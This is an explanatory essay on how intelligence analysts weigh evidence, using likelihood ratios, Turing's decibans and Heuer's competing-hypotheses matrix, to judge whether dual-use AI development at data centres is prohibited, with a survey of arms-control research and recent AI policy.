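# Diagnosticity of Evidence in Judging the Intent Behind Dual-Use AI Work

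## What makes evidence diagnostic

Diagnosticity, a term intelligence analysts use, is how much a piece of evidence helps an observer choose between rival explanations of the same facts. By elementary probability, a fact bears on a question only if it is more likely under one answer than under another. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because outsiders trying to learn what a state or company is developing can often see little more than buildings, chips and contracts.

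Suppose a satellite image shows a very large data centre with a double fence and a guarded gate, and public records show that the owner has contracts with the army. An analyst has to judge whether the people inside are doing permitted work or developing something that a law or treaty forbids. All of these facts would be expected at any site full of expensive chips whose owner sells computing to the army among other customers. Although each fact looks suspicious, the analyst may have them all right and still be about as uncertain as before.

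A sign is any observable fact offered as evidence of what an AI programme is for. The two rival explanations are the civilian hypothesis, that the activity is permitted work (including lawful work for an army), and the prohibited hypothesis, that it is not permitted.

### Which AI work is prohibited

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Most large AI projects are dual-use, because the chips that train a translation model can also train targeting software. Far fewer involve prohibited work, which is AI development that a law or agreement in force forbids or that a specific proposed one would forbid. As of December 2026, most of the bans that people have in mind when they worry about a guarded data centre are proposals.

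Eight prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). Another began to apply on 2 December 2026. It targets AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the legal wording, which forbids placing a system for generating such content on the market, putting it into service or using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not list training a model, so a photograph of a data centre is almost worthless as evidence of a breach. An app store listing would be more useful to an investigator because it can show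 that a system has been placed on the market.

No treaty is dedicated to autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states have put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

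The United States and China may have an understanding on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreed text, and Bessent's account varied. At one point he said the rule covered "any military decisions", and at another only the launch of a major operation. Either version would limit how armed forces use AI but not what they build. A general agreement looks remote. On 19 November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

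A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would reach further into the data centre than any other proposal. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that surpasses humans in cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faces long odds in Congress.

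These differences affect the evidence as well as the law. A very large cluster of chips is somewhat relevant to a ban on developing superintelligence, because a developer would presumably need one, but it has almost no relevance to a ban on selling an image-editing app. Until the analyst names the rule, the hypothesis that the work is prohibited has no definite content, so nobody can say how likely any sign would be if it were true.

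### The likelihood ratio

The value of a sign depends on how likely it would be if the work were prohibited and how likely it would be if the work were civilian. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if prohibited) ÷ P(sign, if civilian)

A ratio above 1 favours the prohibited hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours the civilian one. A sign with a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't help distinguish between them, however alarming it looks.

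Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form when one works in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds before the analyst takes the sign into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

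posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To apply this to the data centre, suppose the prohibited hypothesis is that the owner is developing autonomous weapons of a kind that a future treaty would ban, and that its prior probability is 5%. We can compare the guards and fence, as evidence for this hypothesis, with a series of flight tests in which the owner's drones attack mock targets while the operators' radio link is switched off. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

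| | Guards and fence | Flight tests with the link off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the work is prohibited | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Probability if the work is civilian | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 30 |
| 5% becomes, if the sign is present | 5.3% | 61% |
| 5% becomes, if the sign is absent | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The guards barely change the odds, from 1:19 to 1:18. The flight tests multiply the same starting odds by 30, to 30:19, which makes the prohibited hypothesis more likely than not.

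Suppose that 100 of 2,000 data centres house prohibited work. Guards stand outside 95 of those 100 and 1,710 of the other 1,900, so an analyst who investigates every guarded site will visit 1,805 sites to find 95 violators. Flight tests take place at 30 of the prohibited sites and 19 of the others, so an analyst who investigates every site with flight tests will visit 49 sites to find 30 violators.

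A sign that most violators never show can be stronger evidence of a violation than one that nearly all of them show. People tend to find this surprising, probably because they naturally ask, "Would a violator do this?" For the guards, the answer is yes 95 times in 100. But that is the probability of guards given prohibited work, and the analyst needs the probability of prohibited work given guards, which is 1 in 19.

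The denominator also limits how high the likelihood ratio can go. No probability can exceed 1, so if 90% of civilian developers show a sign, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.11. If that sign is posted guards, seeing them would raise a 5% probability of a violation only to 5.5%, even if every violator posted them. Further study of violators can't raise this limit, because it depends only on how often civilian developers show the sign.

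The absence of a sign is also evidence, and the bottom row of the table shows that it follows a different pattern. A common sign can be nearly useless when present and moderately useful when missing. Missing guards, for example, would halve the odds of a violation, because only one violator in twenty does without them, compared with one civilian owner in ten. Flight tests are more informative when present than when absent. Since 70% of violators never run them, finding none lowers the probability of a violation only from 5% to 3.6%. Both figures assume that the analyst has established that the sign is absent, which takes more than failing to notice it.

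The 0.01 in the table is an average over all kinds of civilian owner, from web hosts to arms manufacturers, but the owner in the photograph is known to work for the army. Suppose one in ten lawful defence contractors tests drones with the link off, perhaps to see how they cope with jamming, and the figure for violators stays at 0.30. The likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 30, and the flight tests raise the probability of a violation from 5% to about 14% instead of 61%. The analyst therefore has to compare the violator with the innocent owner who most resembles this one.

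### Weight of evidence and the deciban

In 1940 or 1941, the mathematician Alan Turing was leading the British attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and he needed a practical way to score clues about the machine's settings. In his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, a modern typeset edition), he calls the odds form "the factor principle" and the likelihood ratio "the factor". I. J. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, notes in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) that the statistician Harold Jeffreys already knew the theorem. Good credits Turing with the appealing vocabulary and with a unit of measurement.

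The unit is the deciban. Turing took the logarithm of the factor, a quantity that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had called the weight of evidence in 1878, and multiplied it by ten:

weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them. A negative score counts against the hypothesis. The name "deciban" comes from Banbury, the town where printers produced the sheets for Banburismus, a procedure that narrowed down the possibilities for one of the Enigma machine's wheels. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that the logarithm was practical because it turns multiplication into addition, which clerks can do faster. The name's origin stayed secret for decades. Good's 1950 book did not mention Banbury and presented the unit as borrowed from acoustics, where engineers measure sound in decibels.

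In these units a prior of 5% is −12.8 decibans, where zero means even odds. The guards add 0.2. The flight tests add 14.8, which by itself would raise the prior to +2.0, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. If that is right, the guards add too little to perceive, and an analyst who feels more suspicious on seeing them is reacting to something other than their evidential weight.

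Turing's own example, about a man who may have died of heart failure, shows the same reversal as the flight tests. Turing admits that the figures are probably wrong. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, and half have a bedroom on the ground floor. Among men who die of other causes, a quarter die in bed and one in twenty has a ground-floor bedroom. Dying in bed is more common than having a ground-floor bedroom among men who die of heart failure, but it is weaker evidence of heart failure, at 4.3 decibans compared with 10.

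Scores from several signs can be added only if the signs are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, as Good states in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. The army contracts and the flight tests don't meet this condition, because lawful defence contractors are more likely than other civilian owners to have both.

Even if 70% of violators never run the flight tests, so that an analyst who looks for them usually finds nothing, the search can yield more evidence on average than a search for a common sign. Turing's method was to calculate this average, the expected weight of evidence, before collecting any. Suppose the work really is prohibited. Looking for guards yields 0.2 decibans with probability 0.95 and −3.0 with probability 0.05, an average of 0.07. Looking for flight tests yields 14.8 with probability 0.30 and −1.5 with probability 0.70, an average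 of 3.4, which is more than forty times as much.

Good's list also includes a theorem for hypotheses that combine several possibilities, as "prohibited work" usually does. The factor for the combined hypothesis is the average of the factors for its members, each weighted by its share. Suppose half of all prohibited programmes are run by armed forces, which hold the flight tests with probability 0.50, and half by companies, which do so with probability 0.10. The ratio is 50 for armed forces and 10 for companies, which gives the average of 30 in the table. An analyst who has ruled out a military programme should use 10.

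### Heuer's matrix

Few analysts calculate likelihood ratios, but *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) explains the idea to them in words. The book collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986 for internal use at the US Central Intelligence Agency. Heuer illustrates diagnosticity with a medical analogy. A high temperature is diagnostic of whether a patient is ill, but it is nearly useless for determining which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause fever.

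A huge cluster in a data centre is strong evidence that somebody is doing large-scale computing, but it doesn't justify the same confidence about their purpose. Heuer gives a military example in which many of the standard warning indicators of an attack also fit the hypothesis that the other side is moving troops as a bluff, to apply diplomatic pressure.

Heuer's remedy is a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out in eight steps. The analyst

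1. lists all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently;
2. lists the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things that ought to be visible but are not;
3. draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each hypothesis;
4. rewords the hypotheses where necessary and deletes evidence with no diagnostic value;
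5. works down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis at its head;
6. asks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or misleading;
7. reports the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, including the losers;
8. names future events that would show the analysis to be going wrong.

Heuer considers the third step the most important and the least intuitive. In ACH, analysts take one item of evidence at a time and work across its row, asking how well it fits each hypothesis, whereas people tend to take a favourite hypothesis and check whether each item fits it. The matrix below applies the step to the data centre and adds a third hypothesis, hedging, which means building a capability that would serve a prohibited purpose without having decided to use it that way. C stands for consistent and I for inconsistent, and the entries are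 again illustrative.

| Sign | Civilian | Prohibited | Hedging | Keep the row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cluster | C | C | C | No |
| Guards and fence | C | C | C | No |
| Army contracts | C | C | C | No |
| Billing records show that outside commercial customers used all the computing time last year | C | I | C | Yes |

Someone who started from the hypothesis of prohibited work would find three items that seem to confirm it and one document that doesn't fit, and might well explain the document away. Reading across the rows of the matrix shows that the three items fit every hypothesis, so they don't favor any of them. Heuer has the analyst move these items to a separate list to keep a record of them. The one remaining item, the document, counts against prohibited work. No row separates civilian work from hedging, so the analyst can either merge those two hypotheses or look for evidence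 that would distinguish them.

Heuer then tries to disprove the hypotheses. He ranks them by how few inconsistencies each has and gives little weight to the number of items that fit, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. With two hypotheses, this approach largely agrees with Turing's arithmetic. The flight tests are strong evidence of prohibited work mainly because they are so improbable (0.01) if the work is civilian. Their tolerable fit with the prohibited hypothesis contributes much less. Likewise, the case against the data centre's owner depends mainly on evidence that would be improbable if the work were innocent.

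As Heuer admits, the letters are cruder than the ratios because a plus or minus cannot express degrees of inconsistency. An analyst might mark a sign with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 under the two hypotheses as C and C and drop it, losing 0.2 decibans. That loss is trivial for one row but may matter to someone who hopes to add up a great many. For such cases, Heuer suggests writing in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is calculated from those probabilities. Whether analysts who follow the procedure judge better is an empirical question.

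A matrix also can't identify the right hypothesis if the analyst left it out. Turing makes the same point about ciphers. After an example that weighs a fixed rule against pure chance, he calls the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allows only two possibilities when there are endless others. In the AI case, the hypothesis most likely to be left out is hedging.

### "Consistent with", and reports that may be wrong

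Much loose reasoning about intent relies on the phrase "consistent with". A sign is consistent with a hypothesis if it could well occur when the hypothesis is true, but it is evidence for the hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The guards are consistent with prohibited work but are barely evidence for it. A sign can even be consistent with a hypothesis and count against it. If 40% of prohibited programmes publish research papers and 80% of civilian ones do, publication is consistent with prohibited work, but observing it halves the odds that a programme is prohibited.

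Heuer uses an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason to show how evidence can fit a guess without favoring it over the alternatives. Subjects saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and hearing whether each one conformed. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" would propose 8, 10, 14 and hear that it did. But the true rule was any three ascending numbers, so every sequence that fit the guess also fit the true rule, and these successes were no evidence for one over the other. Proposing ascending odd numbers would have exposed the mistake at once. Only six of the 29 subjects were right the first time they thought they had the answer.

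The phrase "there is no evidence that" needs the same care as "consistent with". Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, US intelligence reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer objects that this statement did not address whether analysts would expect to see signs of a test if India were preparing one and hiding the preparations. If they would not, seeing none was almost as likely with a test coming as without one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

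Diagnosticity also differs from reliability, which concerns whether the sign is really there. The satellite image is highly reliable, but the fence it shows provides only 0.2 decibans of evidence. If the analyst learns of the flight tests only through an informant, the evidence is the informant's report, and its likelihood ratio must account for the informant's mistakes. Suppose the informant reports tests 90% of the time when they happened and 10% of the time when they did not. The probability of a report is then 0.34 if the work is prohibited (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) and about 0.11 if it is civilian (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10). The likelihood ratio drops from 30 to 3.1, and the posterior probability of prohibited work drops from 61% to 14%.

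Most of that damage comes from false alarms. With an informant who invents tests only 1% of the time and still catches 90% of the real ones, the posterior is about 44%. Rare signs are especially vulnerable because so few civilian owners show them that even occasional false reports outnumber the true ones.

ACH deals with reliability mostly in its sixth step, where the analyst rechecks the few items the conclusion depends on and asks whether the source could be wrong or the information manipulated. In the third step, the analyst may also note how easily someone could fake or conceal each item. It also makes sense to concentrate the checks on the most diagnostic evidence because a mistake about the flight tests puts the analyst's estimate off by nearly sixty percentage points, compared with less than three for a mistake about the fence.

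## The view that AI activity does not reveal intent

The flight tests in the data-centre example are unusually good evidence, and several scholars doubt that outsiders will see much like them. In their view, a rival can observe mostly chips, electricity, secrecy and government contracts, all of which have likelihood ratios close to 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, records a simple form of the argument made by sceptics of arms control, who claim that a general-purpose technology from the civilian world will be exceptionally hard to control.

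The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have developed this idea most fully. They point out in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited missiles and nuclear programmes by treaty but not cyber weapons. They attribute the difference to two properties, distinguishability and integration.

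### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- physical characteristics (a warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, while a lethal microbe with peaceful uses is too small to see);
- development pathways, meaning whether military and civilian versions need the same equipment and manufacturing methods;
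- deployment patterns, such as where the owner puts the thing and how it operates there;
- conversion speed, because a slow switch from civilian to military use gives others time to notice.

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy. It is high when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, since artillery, for example, is common in armies but has few civilian uses beyond avalanche control.

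The two properties cause different problems for a treaty. When distinguishability is low, states need more information to detect a violation and usually have to send inspectors to get it. Inspectors learn too much when integration is high. An inspector who checks that a commercial drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how its best power systems work and which factories to bomb in a war.

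Low distinguishability means that signs visible from outside have likelihood ratios near 1. Integration affects the evidence less directly, by giving innocent owners good reasons to keep inspectors away from better signs that may exist inside the building. A refusal is then weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose 95% of violators would refuse an inspection. If the technology is niche and only 10% of innocent owners would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the technology is used throughout the army and economy, and 80% of innocent owners would refuse, the ratio is about 1.2.

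### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 by their count. Because five of them changed character over time, the test covers 29 episodes. The table groups the episodes by the two properties and counts those in which states reached some agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
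|---|---|---|
| Niche | 2 episodes, 2 with agreements | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements |
| Highly integrated | 16 episodes, 16 with agreements | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. In three of the 18, the victors of a war imposed the agreement on the losers.

Negotiators had the least trouble with technologies that were distinguishable and niche. Long-range missiles from 1970 onwards are the main example. When technologies were distinguishable but highly integrated, states tended to avoid or restrict inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship while it was still in the shipyard.

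Nuclear technology is used in few areas, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted intrusive inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

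Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination, indistinguishable and highly integrated, the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, the subject of three failed rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During the talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. Inspections might in principle have settled such questions, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk to US military and civilian activities in space.

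Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any clue to their purpose deep in the code, and AI to be part of so many other systems that states will refuse to open it to inspection. They maintained this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they propose that leading states and companies adopt standards to make military AI recognisable.

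The historical record is better evidence about treaties than about likelihood ratios. It shows whether states agreed on limits and in what form, but negotiations fail for many reasons besides uncertainty about what the other side is building. The archives do help, because they show that officials worried about this uncertainty. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves and found strong support for the theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, but some of the sorting is debatable. They gave chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identical scores, rating both as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration. Yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and grouped chemical weapons, which have a treaty with intrusive inspections, with nuclear technology. If they had put chemical weapons in the dead zone, chemical weapons would have been a clear exception to it.

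AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, along with technologies that only enhance other weapons, because states gain little from limiting them and including them would have overstated the support for the theory. That was a fair decision, but it means AI's place in the dead zone is extrapolated from drones, satellites and cyber weapons.

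### What pushes the ratios towards 1

Vaynman and Volpe grade whole technologies, whereas an analyst has to weigh particular signs. The most obvious signs of AI work are weak evidence of intent, because training a large model takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity, cooling and skilled engineers whether the project is civilian or prohibited. Suppose that 60% of prohibited programmes and 50% of comparable civilian ones need a very large cluster. Seeing one then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Once the analyst knows the cluster's size, an electricity substation next door adds no further evidence. Its ratio is exactly 1, because a cluster that large needs a substation whatever its purpose.

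In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey, then at OpenAI, divides the life of a foundation model into four parts and traces the ambiguity through all of them. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

Inputs are the hardest to tell apart. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, that of data as low, and that of computing power as low to medium.

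Inferring intent from an AI model's capabilities gets harder as models improve. A model built for medical diagnosis could help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first, and the more general the model is, the less work it takes to adapt. Outsiders can learn a missile's range from its specifications, but they have to test a model to find out what it can do, and states usually test military applications in secret.

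When a company puts an AI system to use, it can turn a customer-service system into a tool for intelligence analysis, or a program that schedules deliveries into one that schedules military supplies. Such changes take little computation with fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on specialised data.

For deployment, Hickey compares the percentage gain in military capability with the percentage gain in civilian capability that produced it. If the ratio is close to 1, a state that improves its civilian models improves its army almost as much, so an observer can't treat even sincere civilian work as harmless. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was still low, because the models were too unreliable for many military settings, but expected it to rise. These are one analyst's judgements, unsupported by measurements, but they show that the ambiguity continues after training.

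Secrecy is also weak evidence of intent, because it looks the same to an outsider whatever the motive. Violators hide their work from inspectors, while ordinary developers hide theirs from competitors and thieves. Hickey notes that a finished model fits in relatively small files, which someone could copy without being easily detected, and that companies closely guard the details of their algorithms. Lawful defence work is routinely secret too.

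Ties to the state are weak evidence of intent where most large firms have them. Brian Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), argues that theories like Hickey's pay too much attention to the technology. The United States worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, so the chips alone can't explain its fear. Kot adds two features of a country's political economy: how subordinate private firms are to the state, and how closely the civilian and military industries are connected.

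Kot lists company-level signs that an observer might use to judge these ties. They include

- the share of revenue from defence customers;
- executives with military or government backgrounds;
- membership of military-linked research groups;
- state shareholdings, including "golden shares" that carry a veto;
- subsidies and cheap state loans;
- Communist Party organisations inside the firm.

If every large firm in a country must have a party organisation, finding one in a particular firm has a likelihood ratio of 1. The other signs also become weaker evidence as more ordinary firms take state money or sell to the army. Kot cites research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation even more deeply than China does, so a Chinese analyst looking at American AI companies should have much the same difficulty.

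Kot's evidence comes from US export controls. In 1996 American firms could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (an old measure of processing speed) to civilian users in China without a licence, but only up to 2,000 to military users. This policy assumed that officials could tell the two kinds of user apart, but they later lost confidence that they could. Kot counted the Chinese organisations on the US Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named buyers, and used a language model to sort the official reasons for listing them. The number listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. Washington had already stopped relying on distinctions between buyers in October 2022, when it began requiring licences for advanced computing and chip-making technology bound for anywhere in China.

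The counts show what American officials believed and were willing to act on, which may differ from what Chinese firms were doing. Kot concedes that growing hostility could have caused both the controls and the belief that Chinese firms were indistinguishable from the army, and a study of one country can't easily separate the effect of the hostility from that of the belief. Kot's argument also combines two effects that an analyst should keep separate. If a state can commandeer any company, prohibited work is more likely at every company, which raises the prior odds. If the state also has ties with every company, the likelihood ratio for those ties is about 1, so they don't help identify the companies doing prohibited work. An analyst could reasonably become more suspicious of a whole industry while becoming less able to tell which of its firms to suspect.

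### Hedging, mixed programmes and later conversion

All this assumes that a programme has a purpose that outsiders merely have trouble discovering. A more radical argument is that the programme may have no settled intent.

Civilian nuclear power raised this problem decades ago. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1957 US intelligence report warning that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. A 1963 estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Five years later the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be the closest to a bomb. A country could reach that position without having decided to build a bomb. Hickey gives the example of Japan, which could make nuclear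 weapons but is not pursuing them, and which gains leverage in security talks from that ability.

A government that finances a large AI cluster might expect commercial benefits and want the option of military use in a crisis, while leaving open whether it would ever break a treaty. Even a perfect informant in the prime minister's office could not report that decision, because the prime minister would not have made it.

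Other programmes have several purposes at once. In 1962 US intelligence had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme but found that it used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military missiles, so a launch site could be both civilian and military. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a single AI cluster may likewise serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

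Intent can also form after the work being judged. Suppose a company trains a model for lawful purposes in March, and a new government orders it to adapt the model for a banned weapon in November. No sign visible in March could have resulted from the intent to build the weapon, because that intent did not yet exist. Some signs might still have revealed attitudes that made such an order more likely.

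These cases undermine the comparison between two hypotheses. If a cluster does both kinds of work, the civilian and prohibited hypotheses are both partly true, so they are not exclusive. If the owner is hedging, neither "they mean to break the rule" nor "they have no interest in breaking it" is right, so the hypotheses do not cover every possibility. Leaving out the right hypothesis can badly distort the arithmetic. Suppose the sign is a contract clause that lets the army take over a cluster in an emergency. The figures are again illustrative.

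| | Prior probability | Probability of the clause | After seeing it | After seeing it, if the analyst forgot hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 70% | 0.10 | 28% | 70% |
| Hedging | 25% | 0.60 | 60% | not considered |
| Prohibited | 5% | 0.60 | 12% | 30% |

An analyst who considers only two explanations puts the chance of prohibited work at 30%. Adding hedging as a third lowers it to 12%, because most owners who would sign such a clause are hedgers. The clause is good evidence that the owner is not simply running a business, but an analyst who hasn't considered hedging will mistake this for evidence of a violation.

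One remedy is to ask the narrower question of whether any prohibited work is going on at the site now. The answers "some" and "none" exclude each other and cover every case. But in a mixed programme, "some" may be very little. Suppose 2% of the computing jobs at a site are prohibited, and an inspector examines ten jobs at random. The chance of finding nothing is 82%, compared with 100% at a site with no prohibited work, so a clean result lowers a 5% prior probability of a violation only to 4.1%. The inspector would have to examine about 150 jobs to bring the chance of missing the violation below 5%.

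Another fix is to merge hypotheses that no evidence distinguishes, as Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007) explain for users of Heuer's method in *Business and Competitive Analysis*. In the table, the takeover clause is equally likely under hedging and under prohibited work. An analyst with no other evidence would merge these two into one hypothesis, that the owner wants the ability to do prohibited work, with a probability of 72%.

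That is a fairly confident finding about capability, but it does not establish a breach. The odds of hedging over prohibited work were 5 to 1 before the analyst saw the clause, and seeing it did not change them, so a report's judgement that the site is "probably hedging" would rest entirely on the prior. The distinction still matters in law, because hedging does not break a rule that forbids only the prohibited use. A government that imposes penalties based on the combined hypothesis will mostly punish people who have done nothing illegal.

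The US controls of October 2022 come close to this merger. Kot quotes two export-control experts who say officials believed China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". A government can adopt that position without knowing anybody's intentions, and it may be sensible when the technology for harmless and harmful uses is indistinguishable. But innocent buyers then face the same restrictions as guilty ones, which gives them less reason to avoid harmful uses.

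The decision to merge hypotheses is based on the evidence available now, so new evidence can separate them again. The view is most open to challenge on whether such evidence is likely to turn up.

### Does the argument cover every sign?

Civilian and prohibited programmes share their inputs, so evidence of those inputs is nearly worthless, but other evidence may still reveal intent. The argument does not apply to signs that come from something other than scale, commercial secrecy or ordinary dealings with the state, and Hickey's ratings include some candidates. Hickey rates hardware in deployed systems as highly distinguishable. A general model might predict a missile's path, but stopping the missile takes specialised equipment that has a limited range and is expensive to repurpose. Fine-tuning data is also more revealing than the vast general collections that developers use at the start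 of training. A company that says it builds shopping assistants would struggle to explain why it fine-tuned a model to follow missile launchers in satellite images.

Distinguishability can also change, as it did with Soviet rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because it couldn't reliably tell missiles from space launchers. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while military missiles sat in hardened underground silos. US analysts easily separated the two in a 1971 estimate, and Washington stopped demanding inspections in the strategic arms talks of that decade. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the rockets themselves and much less to better American satellites. Over the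 same years, military and civilian space technology went from being easy to tell apart to being nearly indistinguishable.

Military AI might diverge from civilian AI as the rockets did. Hickey points out that a drone needs a model small and fast enough to run on board, with good spatial navigation, whereas an office assistant can rely on a distant data centre. AI for scientific research and AI for military planning are less likely to diverge, because the same general abilities are useful for both.

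Vaynman and Volpe's theory also allows that good evidence of intent may exist. In 1967 a US official wrote that what goes on inside nuclear facilities "is usually impossible to determine without inspection". This implies that inspection could determine it, and the treaty of the following year relied on that. Vaynman and Volpe predict that states will refuse the access needed to inspect AI because it would expose too much else, but the evidence could still exist. For now, outsiders know equally little about intent whether the evidence is absent or inaccessible, but a better method of inspection could help only if the evidence exists.

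The value of evidence about AI activity also depends on what the rule forbids. Daley places frontier computing between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it, but they see only its size. If the rule forbids a purpose, such as training software for a banned weapon, size is nearly useless as evidence. If it forbids undeclared training runs above a certain size, size is most of what an inspector needs to establish, and the developer's intentions hardly matter.

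Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states could try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, because outsiders can observe the effects of an action even when they can't interpret a laboratory. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

This drawback is part of a wider pattern in Hickey's account, in which signs tend to become more informative as a project advances. Inputs reveal the least about purpose, though Hickey adds that they are also the least threatening. Weapons hardware reveals the most but appears late. Late evidence may be enough to enforce a ban on deploying autonomous weapons, since tests usually come before deployment. A ban on developing superintelligence is harder to enforce this way, because the developer could complete the forbidden act inside a data centre without building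 any distinctive hardware. An outsider without access to the computing itself would have only the inputs as evidence.

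## How often ordinary AI developers show the suspicious signs

Analysts can test part of this pessimism by counting how many ordinary developers show the suspicious signs. If inputs, secrecy and government contracts have likelihood ratios close to 1, that share must be large. The share of violators who show the signs, which is the ratio's numerator, remains a guess because few of the relevant bans are in force and nobody has a list of programmes that broke them. But a decent count of civilian developers is enough to set an upper limit on the ratio. If half of them show a sign, its ratio is at most 2, even if every violator shows it.

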